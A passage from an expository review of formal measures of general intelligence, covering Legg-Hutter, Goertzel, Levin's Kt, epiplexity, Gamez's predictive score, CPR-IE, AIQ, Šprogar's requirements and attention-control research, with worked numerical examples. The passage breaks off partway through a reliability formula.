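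The rat is a poor objection to this definition because Wang does not divide ability by brain size, so he has no reason to rank the rat above the human. The powerful new computer is a better objection, because a machine with enough knowledge and resources for every task it met would not need intelligence in Wang's sense, however well it performed. Wang accepts something close to this, and thinks it explains why people stop regarding a problem as an AI problem once a program has solved it, since the program then has all it needs and is merely computing. By the same reasoning, a doctor who instantly recognises a familiar disease shows less intelligence than a student who has to puzzle it out. That may suit a definition based on adaptation, but not one that ranks systems by the accuracy of their predictions.

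Wang also argues that giving a limited system more resources does not necessarily make it more like an unlimited one. If so, AIXI may be a poor guide to how real systems should work. *Cognitive Bias for Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives this some support by arguing that perception, planning and memory would not enable an unlimited agent to do anything new, because they serve to save computation and speed up learning. An agent with infinite computing power could play perfect chess without planning, by examining every possible game. But the paper also proposes building real systems by adding those functions to an unlimited model, which assumes that the two kinds of system have more in common than Wang believes.

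*Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2010) introduced the "efficient" measure, which divides performance by the resources used. It also replaced the strict preference for simple environments with adjustable weights for goals and environments, which can reflect what a system is likely to face. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* combines time, memory and energy into a single measure of resource use, but doesn't specify how to convert between them, such as how many joules count as one second.

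The rat example is a fair objection to this measure, because the rat would outrank the human by getting the same results with a smaller brain. Dividing by the resources used can also favour bad predictors. Suppose three programs answer yes-or-no questions. One is right 95% of the time and uses 1,000 units of computation per question, another is right 60% of the time and uses 10 units, and the third flips a coin and uses 1 unit.

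| Program | Accuracy ÷ cost | Accuracy above chance ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|
| 95% correct, 1,000 units | 0.00095 | 0.00045 |
| 60% correct, 10 units | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Coin flip, 1 unit | 0.5 | 0 |

The coin-flipper has by far the highest plain ratio. Counting only accuracy above chance removes its advantage, but the 60% program still scores 22 times as high as the 95% program. Alongside the ratio, Goertzel keeps a second measure that ignores resource use. Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller (2014), in *Attention Allocation*, call resource constraint the critical factor shaping real-world general intelligence. That can be true even if the score leaves out resource use, since scarcity can determine how a system works without being part of what makes it intelligent.

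### The giant table

The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that gives a stronger reason to include a limit. It looks up every reply in an enormous table, yet it passes the Turing test, in which judges exchange typed messages with a machine and try to tell it from a person. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that this objection applies to their measure, as it does to any test that considers only behaviour. Prediction scores also consider only behaviour, so the objection applies to them too.

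A small prediction task shows how large such a table can be. An examiner gives an agent 100 random binary digits and asks for the next one. The hidden rule is that the next digit is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. One agent stores an answer for every possible string, which takes 2^100 entries, or about 1.3 × 10^30. At a billion entries a second, writing the table would take 40 trillion years. Another agent counts the ones and checks whether the total is odd, which takes a few lines of code. Both agents predict perfectly, so both have a log loss of zero.

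A limit on memory separates them because no real machine could hold the table. A score that penalizes memory use separates them even if someone built the table. Legg and Hutter mention a similar proposal by David Dowe, who would require a machine taking the Turing test to have a compressed representation of the subject.

Either the agent or a designer also has to fill in the table. If the agent fills it in from experience, it can't use the answer for one string to predict the answer for any other. Nearly every string it meets will be new, and on each new one it will lose one bit, the same as by guessing. If a designer who knows the rule fills in the table, the designer has done the predictive work.

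Legg and Hutter reply that they do not care whether a machine's methods are clever or absurdly wasteful, as long as it can solve a huge range of problems. This is consistent with defining intelligence by results, and it doesn't affect how anyone ranks real systems, since nobody will ever build the full table.

Small tables are common and useful, however. Children memorise multiplication tables, and an agent that only sees strings of 10 binary digits can store all 1,024 answers. A resource limit allows some memorised answers but prevents a system from becoming general by memorising everything, because the table doubles in size with each extra digit while the counting program hardly grows.

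### Deadlines

Limits on some resources seem to be part of intelligence, while limits on others seem to affect only its practical value. The imaginary rat's smaller brain does not make it more intelligent than a human. But a rat that took a year to solve a puzzle that a human solves in a minute would seem less intelligent, even if it always succeeded eventually.

Prediction gives a reason to treat time differently from memory or energy, because a forecast of Tuesday's weather no longer counts as a forecast if it arrives on Wednesday. Any definition based on predicting real events therefore already includes a time limit, and Legg and Hutter are right that adding one would be superfluous. Their framework has no such limit, because its environments do not change until the agent acts.

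Helgason and Kristinn Thórisson argue that a system working in real time needs an attention mechanism. The world keeps changing while the system computes, so it must select what to process in the time before it has to act. The designer of a specialised system can make that selection in advance, as when an engineer connects a thermostat to a thermometer and nothing else. A general system faces situations and goals that its designer did not foresee, so it has to make the selection itself and revise it as conditions change.

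Suppose a robot's camera takes 30 pictures a second, and the robot needs two seconds to analyse each picture fully. If it works through them in order, after a minute it has finished 30 of the 1,800 pictures and is acting on a scene that is 59 seconds old. If it always skips to the newest picture, it stays within a few seconds of the present but ignores 59 pictures out of 60. It could also analyse a sixtieth of every picture, but how well that worked would depend on whether it picked the part showing an approaching car or a part showing only sky.

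A computer 60 times as fast could analyse every picture fully, but it would still have to choose which conclusions to draw, because a scene supports far more conclusions than are useful to the system. Faster hardware therefore changes what the system has to select, but only unlimited computation would remove the need to select.

This argument shows that real general systems need selective attention, but not that a definition has to mention it. Animals need oxygen to think, but nobody includes oxygen in a definition of intelligence. In the prediction definition, limited attention is more useful as a condition of the test. Under that condition, the examiner has to use situations with too much information and a deadline, so that a system that selects badly will also predict badly.

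### Putting a price on running time

Theorists who want to include running time in a measure of complexity have to decide how to weigh it against program length. Leonid Levin's measure, known as Kt, adds the length of a program in bits to the base-2 logarithm of its running time, so doubling the running time adds as much as one extra bit of program. Suppose two programs produce the same data. One is 50 bits long and takes 2^40 steps, for a total of 90. The other is 70 bits long and takes 2^10 steps, for a total of 80. The second program ranks as simpler under Kt, even though the first ranks as simpler under Kolmogorov complexity, which counts only length.

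Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior applies the same idea to prediction. A prior is the probability that a predictor assigns to each hypothesis before receiving any data. Under the speed prior, a hypothesis starts with a lower probability if it takes a long program to state or a long time to compute. The resulting predictions are less accurate than those of an ideal predictor with unlimited time, but a computer can produce them.

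Legg and Hutter suggest using either Kt or the speed prior in a practical version of their test. This does not contradict their objection to resource limits, because both give less weight to environments that take a long time to simulate, without limiting how long the agent can compute.

José Hernández-Orallo used Kt to grade the questions in his C-Test, which asks people or programs to complete series of letters. The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, and the next letter is m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12 because it interleaves two patterns. One runs backwards through the alphabet (a, z, y, x) and the other skips every second letter (a, c, e), so the next letter is g.

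### Information for a limited observer

A limit on computation also changes what there is to learn. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) starts from older work on randomness. In 1966 Per Martin-Löf defined a random sequence as one that passes every test of randomness a computer could carry out, however long the test takes. Cryptographers later required a sequence to pass only the tests that finish in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

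The relaxed definition makes randomness depend on the observer. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short secret key into a long string of digits, for example 256 digits into a million. The output has low Kolmogorov complexity because the generator and the key are enough to reproduce it. An observer with the key can predict every digit with zero loss, while an observer with realistic computing power but no key can only guess, and loses about one bit per digit. Cryptographers believe that such generators exist, but nobody has proved it. It would be unfair to penalize a predictor without the key for this loss, because no other predictor with the same information and computing budget could do better.

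Finzi and colleagues divide the information in a dataset into two parts, relative to an observer with a given amount of computation. "Time-bounded entropy" is the part the observer cannot predict, and "epiplexity" is the structure it can learn. They define epiplexity as the information in the model that gives the shortest total description of the data within the computing limit. That total counts both the model and whatever it fails to predict.

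One can roughly estimate epiplexity by training a neural network on the data and measuring the area between its log loss curve and the curve's final level. If the loss averages one bit per token above its final level over the first ten million tokens, then stays at the final level, the estimate is about ten million bits. Random passwords give an area near zero because the loss never falls. Very repetitive text also gives a small area because the loss falls almost at once. Pictures of animals and the code of a complex algorithm give larger areas because the network keeps learning more structure.

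In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to a few simple rules. An observer with unlimited computation can simulate the whole game from the rules and the starting position, so it needs to know nothing else. A limited observer cannot simulate very far ahead, so it benefits from learning about the patterns that emerge, such as "gliders" that travel across the grid. Its best model can therefore contain more structure than the rules that produced the data. This supports Wang's claim that limited and unlimited systems differ in kind, because the knowledge most useful to a limited observer may be useless to an unlimited one.

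Epiplexity, however, describes data and is not a score for the learner. If two networks reached the same final loss on the same data, the slower learner would have the larger area under its loss curve. Finzi and colleagues report that data with higher epiplexity tends to produce models that do better on unfamiliar tasks, but that it does not guarantee success on any particular task.

### Counting the energy

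Djordjevic measures the cost of learning in energy. He defines a system's useful structure as:

C = I(M; Z | H)

Here M is the system's internal state, Z is the set of future facts that matter for its survival or goals, and H is its raw past experience. The formula gives the number of bits M provides about Z beyond what H provides. Learning efficiency is the increase in C divided by the energy the system dissipates as it learns.

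His argument for being selective about what to store has a basis in physics. Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit requires at least about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules of energy at room temperature. Susanne Still and others showed that memory that does not help prediction increases the energy a system must dissipate.

Djordjevic calculates efficiency for example agents that see one relevant digit and one noise digit. Over eight rounds of training, he assumes 16 erasures for the agent that stores only the relevant digit and 24 for the agent that memorises all four combinations. Both gain one bit of useful structure, so their efficiencies are 1/16 and 1/24. A third agent stores only the noise, makes 16 erasures and gains nothing. He chose the numbers of erasures and assumed that each used the theoretical minimum energy, so the result illustrates the formula but does not show how much energy learning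 uses on real hardware.

Djordjevic calls intelligence a "resource-bounded" capacity, but he measures capability as the average probability of success over a chosen range of environments, without including energy. In this he is close to Legg and Hutter. His notion of useful structure also depends on which facts the examiner decides are relevant to survival or success, and he accepts that physics cannot determine that choice.

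### Capability and generality

Hernández-Orallo and several other researchers have since accounted for limited resources in another way. Because no agent with limited resources can solve every problem, they call an agent fully general if it solves all tasks up to some level of difficulty, and they relate difficulty to the resources that a task demands. An agent with modest abilities can then be very general if it reliably solves all the easy tasks, and an expert can be highly capable without being general.

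They begin by plotting an agent's success rate at each level of difficulty. Capability is the area under this curve. They then calculate spread, which measures how far the curve departs from a clean step, with complete success up to some level and complete failure beyond it:

spread = √(capability × (2 × average difficulty of the solved tasks − capability))

Generality is 1 divided by the spread. A normalised version runs from −1 to +1, and an agent whose success does not depend on difficulty gets 0. The invented agents below face tasks with evenly spaced difficulties from 0 to 10.

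| Tasks the agent solves | Capability | Spread | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| All up to difficulty 5, none above | 5 | 0 | +1 |
| Half at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| None up to difficulty 5, all above | 5 | 7.1 | −1 |

An average of correct answers would give all three the same mark. The generality score also detects a lookup table without anyone inspecting the machine. A table with about a billion entries can store the answers to any rule for strings of 30 digits, including rules too irregular to have a short description. But it fails on the odd-or-even rule for 31 digits, which is very easy by Levin's measure. Its generality is low because it succeeds on some very hard tasks and fails on some very easy ones.

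The researchers applied these measures to people, other animals and AI systems. In one test, 496 people solved 23 mazes of varying difficulty. Their average normalised generality was 0.31, and about 13% scored below zero, meaning they tended to fail on the easier mazes. Capability and generality were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.03.

The researchers also reused results from 48 people and 12 programs on letter series like those in the C-Test. The people averaged 0.45 for generality, and more capable people tended to be more general, with a correlation of 0.36. Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet solved some difficult series but were less general than most of the people because they failed on easy series with other kinds of pattern.

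In an image-recognition experiment, people, macaques and six neural networks saw a distorted picture of an object and then had to pick the object from two clear pictures. People scored highest on both capability and generality. Only people and macaques always did reasonably well on the easiest images. The correlation between capability and generality was 0.92 across the eight groups, but the experiment's narrow range of difficulty may have inflated this figure.

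Animals were not always so consistent. Ten rats had to tell a new smell from those they had already met, with up to 72 smells in a session. Their generality was mostly low, because their success hardly depended on how many smells they had to remember. This counts against the idea that a rat's memory for smells works perfectly up to a fixed capacity and then fails. In a different test, which used simple environments with rewards, machines did better than people and were also more general. All the AI systems in these comparisons date from before 2022, so we can't infer much about current language models from the results.

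Psychologists since Charles Spearman have debated whether general ability matters less among more able people. If it does, generality should fall as capability rises, but the researchers found this pattern in almost none of their comparisons. The exception involved 419 programs that classify iris flowers by species. The more capable programs were less general when the researchers rated a flower as difficult if the flowers most similar to it belonged to other species. The pattern disappeared when they rated difficulty by how many questions a decision tree needed to identify the flower.

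## Formulas for predictive intelligence and their trial on small systems

The Legg-Hutter formula adds up rewards, so it does not measure prediction directly. *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Gamez, 2021) proposes adding up the accuracy of an agent's predictions instead. Gamez wanted a measure that would work for people, other animals and machines, and he gives several reasons why reward is a poor basis for one. Two agents may make the same sensible plan for moving a heavy rock 50 metres, but only the stronger one can carry it out and collect the reward. A program may be able to raise its own reward variable without doing anything in its environment. A computer also handles a variable called "reward" exactly as it handles one called "punishment".

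### What Gamez counts as a prediction

Gamez in effect tests each agent on its own umwelt, the biologists' word for the environment as a particular animal perceives it. He compares the agent's predictions with its own internal states, such as its sensor readings, and not with an outside description of its surroundings. Suppose a simple robot, a dog and a person are in the same room. The robot registers distances at the height of its sensors, the dog registers smells that the person cannot detect, and the person sees colours and recognises a pattern on the wall as a map. It would be unfair to test the person on smells or the dog on colours.

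Here, a prediction is a probability distribution over the values of an internal state. The agent might give a 70% chance that a sensor will read 35 and a 30% chance that it will read 37. It can also spread its probability over different times. Predictions do not have to be about the future, so a guess about the Big Bang and a program's choice of label for a photograph both count.

Two situations count as the same state of the environment if the agent can't tell them apart. To an agent without colour vision, a light that flashes red and then green is the same as one that flashes green and then red. The examiner exposes the agent to every distinct state and adds up the accuracy of its predictions. An agent can't raise its score by staying in a dark room, because the darkness counts as only one state.

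### The formula and a worked case

The accuracy of one prediction depends on the Hellinger distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are:

H = √(½ × Σ (√p − √q)²)

Here p is the probability the agent gave to an outcome, q is the outcome's actual probability, and the sum covers all possible outcomes. The match is 1 − H, which is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have no outcome in common.

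The agent's score in one environment is:

PI = (K / L) × the sum of its matches

L is the length of the agent's predictions when written out, and K is their length after compression. Gamez uses the ratio of the two as a proxy for the Kolmogorov complexity of the predictions, and includes it because simple environments are easier to predict.

To score an agent across several environments, he adds up its PI scores and multiplies the total by another factor. This factor is the complexity of all the environments described together, divided by the sum of their separate complexities. It is close to 1 for two very different environments but about ½ for two almost identical ones, so an agent gains little from succeeding in both of the latter.

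He calls the result, Pc, crystallised intelligence, the psychologists' term for stored ability. Fluid intelligence, or Pf, is the rate at which Pc changes. Psychologists normally use "fluid" for the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, so Pf is a narrower idea, closer to speed of learning. An agent that has already learned everything about its environment has a Pf of zero.

In a small invented example, an agent has one sensor that reads "wall" or "empty", and it predicts what the sensor will read after it tries to step forward. If there is a wall ahead, the step fails and the sensor always reads "wall" again. If the way is clear, the agent moves, and the next reading is "wall" in half of the places and "empty" in the rest. A new agent gives each reading a 50% chance, while a trained agent assigns the actual chances.

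| Current reading | Actual chance of "wall" next | New agent's match | Trained agent's match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 100% | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| Empty | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 1.46 | 2.00 |

The new agent's distance in the top row is √(½ × [(√0.5 − 1)² + (√0.5 − 0)²]), or 0.54, so its match is 0.46. Suppose for simplicity that both agents' predictions compress to half their length. Then the new agent scores 0.73 and the trained agent scores 1. If the trained agent does equally well in a near-copy of this environment, its combined score stays at ½ × (1 + 1) = 1. If the second environment is completely different, the same success brings the combined score close to 2. If the training took ten steps, Pf averaged 0.027 per step.

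The new agent knows nothing but has almost three-quarters of the trained agent's score. Gamez compares this to the marks that random guessing earns in a multiple-choice test. He suggests that a future version could subtract the match that a random distribution would get. In the example, that would leave the new agent with 0 and the trained agent with 0.54 before compression. An agent worse than random would have a negative score, and he thinks the idea of negative intelligence needs more thought.

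### Two problems with the scoring

The discount for guessing is essential because K depends on the agent's predictions, not its environment. Suppose there are 1,000 distinct states, and the next reading is "wall" in all of them. An agent that predicts this correctly every time earns 1,000 points for matches, but its predictions are so repetitive that they might compress to 2% of their length, giving a score of 20. Another agent flips a coin and confidently predicts "wall" or "empty". It is right about 500 times and its predictions hardly compress, so it scores about 500. Subtracting what coin-flipping earns would reduce that to about zero. Measuring the environment's complexity instead of the predictions' would also help, since an agent can't make its environment more complex by guessing. A later version of the measure, in *P* (Gamez, 2025), accounts for the complexity of both the predictions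 and the perceived environment.

The other problem arises when the examiner sees an event only once. In a small maze, the examiner can work out the actual probabilities by trying every move, but nobody can repeat a day to find out how often it rains. If the examiner treats whatever happened as having had a probability of 100%, forecasters can raise their expected score by exaggerating their confidence. Someone who believes that the chance of rain is 75% has an expected Hellinger match of 0.55 if they report that belief honestly and 0.75 if they claim to be certain of rain. Log loss is a better score for real events because it avoids this problem. The Hellinger match does have the advantage that one confident mistake cannot ruin an otherwise good record, because the lowest possible match is zero.

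### The maze and the time series

The 2021 experiment used a simulated agent in several mazes made of walls, empty squares and rewards. Three sensors detected what was in front of the agent and on either side, and a fourth detected what was in its own square. The agent could turn left, turn right or try to move forward. It predicted its next sensor readings from what had happened when it made the same move with the same readings before. If it had no such experience, it gave every possible reading an equal probability.

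Gamez first switched off the agent's learning and had it try every movement in every location. This gave him the actual probabilities, including for places that look the same to the agent but lead to different readings. He then switched learning on, let the agent explore, and compared its predictions with those probabilities to calculate Pc. For Pf, he fitted a smooth curve to the recent values of Pc and took its slope at the middle of the period. This produced two graphs that follow one agent over time. He concludes only that a program can calculate both quantities in real time for a small system.

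The 2025 paper reports two experiments, one with an agent in a virtual maze and one with an agent that predicts time-series data (values recorded one after another). Gamez describes them as tests of practical feasibility and concludes that the algorithm could measure both agents' intelligence.

### Putting everyone on one scale

Gamez hopes that the measure will eventually rank humans, animals and AIs on a single ratio scale, like weight, where zero means no weight and 20 kilograms is twice as much as 10. Measuring two toy agents can show that the calculation can be done, but not that a score of 20 means twice as much intelligence as a score of 10.

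Part of the difficulty is that Pc adds up matches, so it grows with the number of internal states. If predictions compress equally well, an agent with 100 sensors and an average match of 0.5 outscores an agent with 10 sensors and an average match of 0.9, by 50 to 9 per state of the environment. Gamez accepts that richer senses should raise the score, since an agent that can follow a bouncing ball is better able to predict it than one that only detects it occasionally. He suggests taking a logarithm to stop the numbers from becoming enormous, which would preserve the order of the agents but not the ratios between their scores. With base-10 logarithms, scores of 100 and 10,000 would become 2 and 4, so a hundredfold difference would become twofold.

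The examiner also has to know which internal states are predictions. The programmer of a maze agent can point to the relevant variables, but nothing in a brain is labelled as a prediction. An examiner could look for predictions in single neurons, groups of neurons or electromagnetic waves, and each choice might give a different score. The same problem arises with a computer if the examiner can see only the contents of its memory. Gamez thinks an estimate based on a reasonable choice of states may often be good enough. But an estimate that depends on the examiner's choice is weak evidence that, for example, a dog is more intelligent than a program.

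A system could even create thousands of internal counters that go up by one at every step, and predict them perfectly in any environment. Because of the compression factor, each counter would add little to the system's score, but it would do so in every environment. Gamez suggests giving less weight to internal states that have little statistical connection with the environment.

Finally, nobody has an independent way to check the ranking. Gamez criticizes existing animal tests for this. IQ scores gain some credibility because they correlate with success in education, but an octopus has no educational record to compare with its score. His own measure has the same problem when applied to an octopus. A universal scale would also have to cover difficult cases, such as a person with pen and paper or a whole community, which *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) includes among the things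 such tests might have to measure. *On the universal definition of intelligence* questions Gamez's claim that an AI system's predictive accuracy is equivalent to its success at its goals, since this may hold only for systems with a single goal.

### Adding a price for resources

The 2021 formulas contain no term for computing time, memory or energy. K is the length of the agent's predictions, not the length of the program that produced them, so a giant table of stored answers gets the same score as a few lines of code that make the same predictions. The measure therefore fits the interpretation of the prediction definition that treats limited attention as a condition of the test, not as part of the score.

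Hardware can affect a score even without such a term. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) uses the Legg-Hutter measure but applies it to an algorithm and its hardware together. The same algorithm does less in a given time on a slower chip, so the pair scores lower.

Jiang (2026), in *CPR-IE*, builds resource use into the formula itself. CPR-IE stands for Compression–Prediction–Resource Intelligence Efficiency:

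I = C^α × P^β / [1 + ln(1 + T/T₀)]^γ

- **C** is the benefit from compression, a reference length divided by the length of the system's own description of the data. That description includes the model and whatever the model fails to predict.
- **P** is the benefit from prediction. It equals e^(−loss/τ), where τ (tau) sets the scale. This P is not Gamez's measure.
- **T** is the amount of one resource that the system uses, such as energy, and **T₀** is a reference amount.
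- **α, β and γ** are positive weights for compression, prediction and resource use.

With average log loss and a suitable choice of τ, P is the geometric mean of the probabilities the system assigned to the actual outcomes. The cautious, bold and coin-flipping weather forecasters from the earlier example would have P values of 0.57, 0.52 and 0.50.

Jiang derives the formula from a few explicit assumptions. One is that a given percentage increase in 1 + T/T₀ always adds the same burden, which is why the formula contains a logarithm. Another is that doubling P multiplies the score by the same factor whatever the values of C and T. That assumption could be wrong, because in a safety-critical application, for example, the right penalty for using more energy may depend on how good the predictions are.

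In this invented example, C, α and β all equal 1. System A has a P of 0.9 and uses ten times the reference amount of energy. System B has a P of 0.8 and uses the reference amount.

| Weight on resources (γ) | System A | System B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.76 | A |
| 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.73 | About equal |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.47 | B |

The ranking reverses near γ = 0.17 and also depends on the reference amount T₀. If T₀ is 100 times as large, A scores higher even with γ = 1, by 0.82 to 0.79. Anyone who reports that B is more efficient therefore has to justify the values of γ and T₀. The price of electricity might justify them for a data centre, while the designer of a battery-powered sensor would have reason to choose a much higher γ.

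If one system is at least as good as another on compression, prediction and resource use, and better on one of them, it scores higher with any positive weights. Otherwise, Jiang suggests specifying a range of plausible weights and choosing the system whose worst score in that range is highest. If γ could be anywhere between 0.1 and 1, A's worst score is 0.26 and B's is 0.47, so B is the safer choice.

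The logarithm makes the penalty much milder than Goertzel's division by resource use, but bad predictors that use few resources still have some advantage. The three programs in the earlier comparison had accuracies of 95%, 60% and 50% and used 1,000, 10 and 1 units of resources. With these accuracies as P, γ = 1 and a reference level of one unit, the coin-flipper still scores highest, at 0.30 against 0.12 for the 95% program. The 95% program comes first only when γ is below about 0.42.

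A researcher could try to estimate the weights by measuring how useful various systems are in practice. But if the more accurate systems always use proportionately more energy, the researcher cannot separate the effect of accuracy on usefulness from the effect of energy use, however many systems are measured. Jiang also warns that energy, delay and memory are not interchangeable, and recommends reporting them separately unless someone has chosen a way to combine them before seeing the rankings. Systems that fail safety requirements or miss hard deadlines should be excluded before scoring, so that good scores elsewhere cannot compensate.

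The argument for CPR-IE is mathematical, and its examples use made-up values rather than measurements of real systems. Jiang calls it "not a universal law or a definition of intelligence itself". CPR-IE ranks systems by efficiency on a chosen set of tasks, so a specialised program could score very highly without being general.

### Tests based on goals

Other researchers have kept reward as the basis and looked for a computable version of the Legg-Hutter measure. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) proposes the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). The test generates environments by writing random programs one bit at a time. Short programs turn up more often than long ones, so the sampling gives simple environments their extra weight without requiring anyone to calculate Kolmogorov complexity. The test then averages the agent's rewards over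 the sample.

The programs are in BF, a language with eight symbols, to which Legg and Veness added a ninth that produces random values. Some random programs never finish, and no general method can identify all of them in advance. The test therefore discards any program that takes more than 1,000 steps to respond to an action. About 90% of programs stay within this limit. The limit applies only to the environment, so AIQ, like Pc, does not penalise an agent for using more computation.

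A simple environment of this kind might return the number of the agent's latest action as the reward. The test runs each environment twice, once with the rewards reversed. An agent that always chooses the same action gains in one run what it loses in the other, so it scores zero, which is also the expected score of an agent that acts at random. To do better, an agent has to find out which actions bring higher rewards in each run.

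The two approaches can also disagree sharply in this environment. An agent that learned to predict the reward for every action and then always chose the worst one would have a negative AIQ but get full credit for its predictions under Gamez's formula. Which result is right depends on whether intelligence is an ability or the successful use of one.

Sampling makes the scores noisy, and Legg and Veness spend much of their effort reducing the noise. They compare agents on the same programs, so that no agent gets an easier set by luck. They also sort the programs into groups by features such as length, and sample most heavily from the groups that affect the result most. This sorting makes the test about four times as efficient. They then use the test to compare several artificial agents over trials of different lengths.

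The choice of programming language affects the results. In a language designed for handling lists, environments based on lists have short programs and appear often in the test, so agents that are good with lists have an advantage. Legg and Veness say that an ideal language would make each challenge as common in the test as it is in the real world, but such a language would be very hard to develop. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* proposes a language for describing games that is deliberately biased towards suitable ones. Gamez avoids this choice by testing each agent in its normal environment, but then different agents take different tests.

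A test also needs a rule for what earns a reward. In AIQ the random program determines the rule, while in most practical tests a designer chooses it. McCane (2026), in *Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence*, asks whether every such choice is arbitrary and proposes a standard reward instead.

*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) proposes an anytime test for examinees of any ability and speed. An examiner can stop the test at any moment and get an approximate score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. The test adapts to the examinee, so it doesn't waste time on environments that are far too easy or far too hard. It also gives complex environments more weight than the Legg-Hutter formula does. The environments must respond immediately, distinguish between good and bad agents, and be balanced in the score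 an agent can expect.

They define four versions of the test, which differ in whether they account for the examinee's speed and whether they can be interrupted. The versions that account for speed have the limit that the Legg-Hutter framework lacks. The 2010 paper is mainly a design for such tests, with five example classes of environment, from simple inference problems to games.

The anytime test can also measure prediction. If an agent's actions affect its rewards but not what it observes next, planning doesn't help, and the test measures only how well the agent predicts a sequence. For example, the test could reward the agent for correctly naming the next letter in a series. Prediction is then a special case of success at goals.

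### Twelve requirements for a learner

*Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence* (Šprogar, 2025) proposes twelve requirements for general intelligence, rather than a score, in systems that learn by predicting signals. It includes a free set of computer tests to check them. Each input is a row of ten binary digits, or bits, with no meaning attached. The learner receives one row at a time and predicts the next. It has learned a repeating series once it can reproduce the whole cycle without help.

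| Requirement | What it demands |
|---|---|
| Uninformed start | Every copy begins in the same state, without knowledge of its environment |
| Determinism | The same inputs always lead to the same state |
| Trace | Every input leaves a permanent trace |
| Time | The order of the inputs makes a difference |
| Refractory period | The system learns only series in which no bit is on twice in a row, as a neuron cannot fire again at once |
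| Saturation | The system cannot learn everything, but can always learn a cycle of two inputs |
| Temporal adaptability | After learning one cycle, the system can learn a longer one |
| Content sensitivity | Some series take longer to learn than others of the same length |
| Context sensitivity | Learning time depends on what the system has already learned |
| Denoising | The system recognises a familiar series despite one wrong bit |
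| Generalisation | The system applies a rule to an input it has never seen |
| Real-time operation | No update takes longer than a fixed limit |

In the generalisation test, the learner sees patterns that move one place to the right at each step and then disappear. It then receives a new pattern, 0001001000, and has to predict 0000100100. Memorising the earlier inputs doesn't help, and neither does tracking which bit usually follows which.

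A system must pass all twelve tests. Tests with random inputs run 5,000 times, and a single failure fails the system. A learner that succeeded on 99.9% of runs would have less than a 1% chance of passing one of these tests. Šprogar tried a small neural network that learned continuously from its prediction errors. After a long random history, it could lose the ability to learn some cycles of just two inputs, and it failed the generalisation test.

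Another of Šprogar's systems passed all the tests. It combined a neural network with statistics about which bits follow which, and had a built-in bias toward treating each change as a sideways shift. But he had adjusted its settings until it passed, and he says it is not intelligent in any meaningful sense. He therefore treats a pass as meaningful only if the system's designers did not know the tests, and reports that no system has passed under that condition.

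The requirement of an uninformed start excludes large language models, because they learn from enormous collections of text before they are tested. Adult humans do not start uninformed either, and Šprogar thinks the condition plausibly holds for people only when the brain's cortex begins to develop. The requirements therefore describe a learner without prior knowledge and do not measure what a trained system can do. By contrast, *SuperARC*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, tests compression and prediction in leading AI models that are already trained, using problems of increasing complexity.

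The trace requirement conflicts with the idea of limited attention. Under the prediction definition, a system may do well because it ignores inputs that don't matter. A system that can never lose the effect of any input also needs a memory that grows for as long as it runs. Šprogar accepts that no system with a fixed memory can meet this requirement exactly, so his test checks only one difficult case over a limited period.

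Šprogar argues that the hypothesis is falsifiable because an unintelligent system that met all twelve requirements would refute it. Such a system would show only that the requirements are not sufficient for general intelligence, and he already accepts that they are not. A generally intelligent system that failed one of the requirements would refute the claim that they are necessary. Determinism looks like the easiest requirement to refute, since it is hard to see why a program would be less general if it sometimes chose at random between equally good guesses.

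## Laboratory tests of attention in people and in AI systems

If general intelligence is good prediction under limited attention, people who are good at selecting what to attend to should also be good at solving unfamiliar problems. Psychologists can check this by giving the same people tests of attention and reasoning and comparing the scores. This comparison is harder for AI systems, partly because there are few good tests of their attention.

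People who do badly on one test of mental ability tend to do worse than average on others, whether the tests involve words, numbers or shapes. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold and summarise it with a statistical factor called *g*, for general intelligence. Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2022), in *Attention control and process overlap theory*, note that *g* predicts school results, job performance and income, but that it only describes the pattern and doesn't identify the mental processes that cause it. Their laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology, led by Randall Engle, has argued for more than twenty years that attention control is a large part of the explanation.

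### How psychologists measure attention and memory

The Engle laboratory defines attention control as the ability to focus on what matters for a task while resisting distraction by other thoughts and events. A common test is the flanker task, in which a person sees a row of five arrows and reports which way the middle one points. All five point the same way on easy trials, but the outer four point the opposite way on hard trials, which people answer more slowly. The traditional score is the person's average time on hard trials minus their average time on easy ones, so a small difference suggests good control.

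The symmetry span task measures working memory. The person alternates between memorizing a location and judging whether an abstract design is symmetrical, then recalls the locations at the end. Burgoyne and colleagues think this task mostly requires "maintenance", or keeping information active despite interruptions. It also requires some "disengagement", or dropping information that no longer matters, such as the design just judged or the locations from an earlier round.

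Burgoyne and Engle (2020) argue in *Attention Control* that fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, depends more on disengagement. The best-known test of fluid intelligence is Raven's Matrices, a three-by-three grid of symbols with the last one missing. Solving it means guessing a rule, testing it, and abandoning it if it fails. Someone who keeps returning to a failed rule wastes time. Burgoyne and Engle describe working memory and fluid intelligence as strongly correlated but distinct, and possibly opposing, abilities.

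Maintenance and disengagement also seem to matter outside reasoning tests. Burgoyne and colleagues cite a study of 567 young adults in which the two functions together accounted for 58% of the variation in reading comprehension, and maintenance had about twice the weight of disengagement.

For decades, weak tests held this research back. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people, as opposed to noise. When two scores are equally variable and equally reliable, the reliability of the difference between them is:

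(r − c) / (1 − c)

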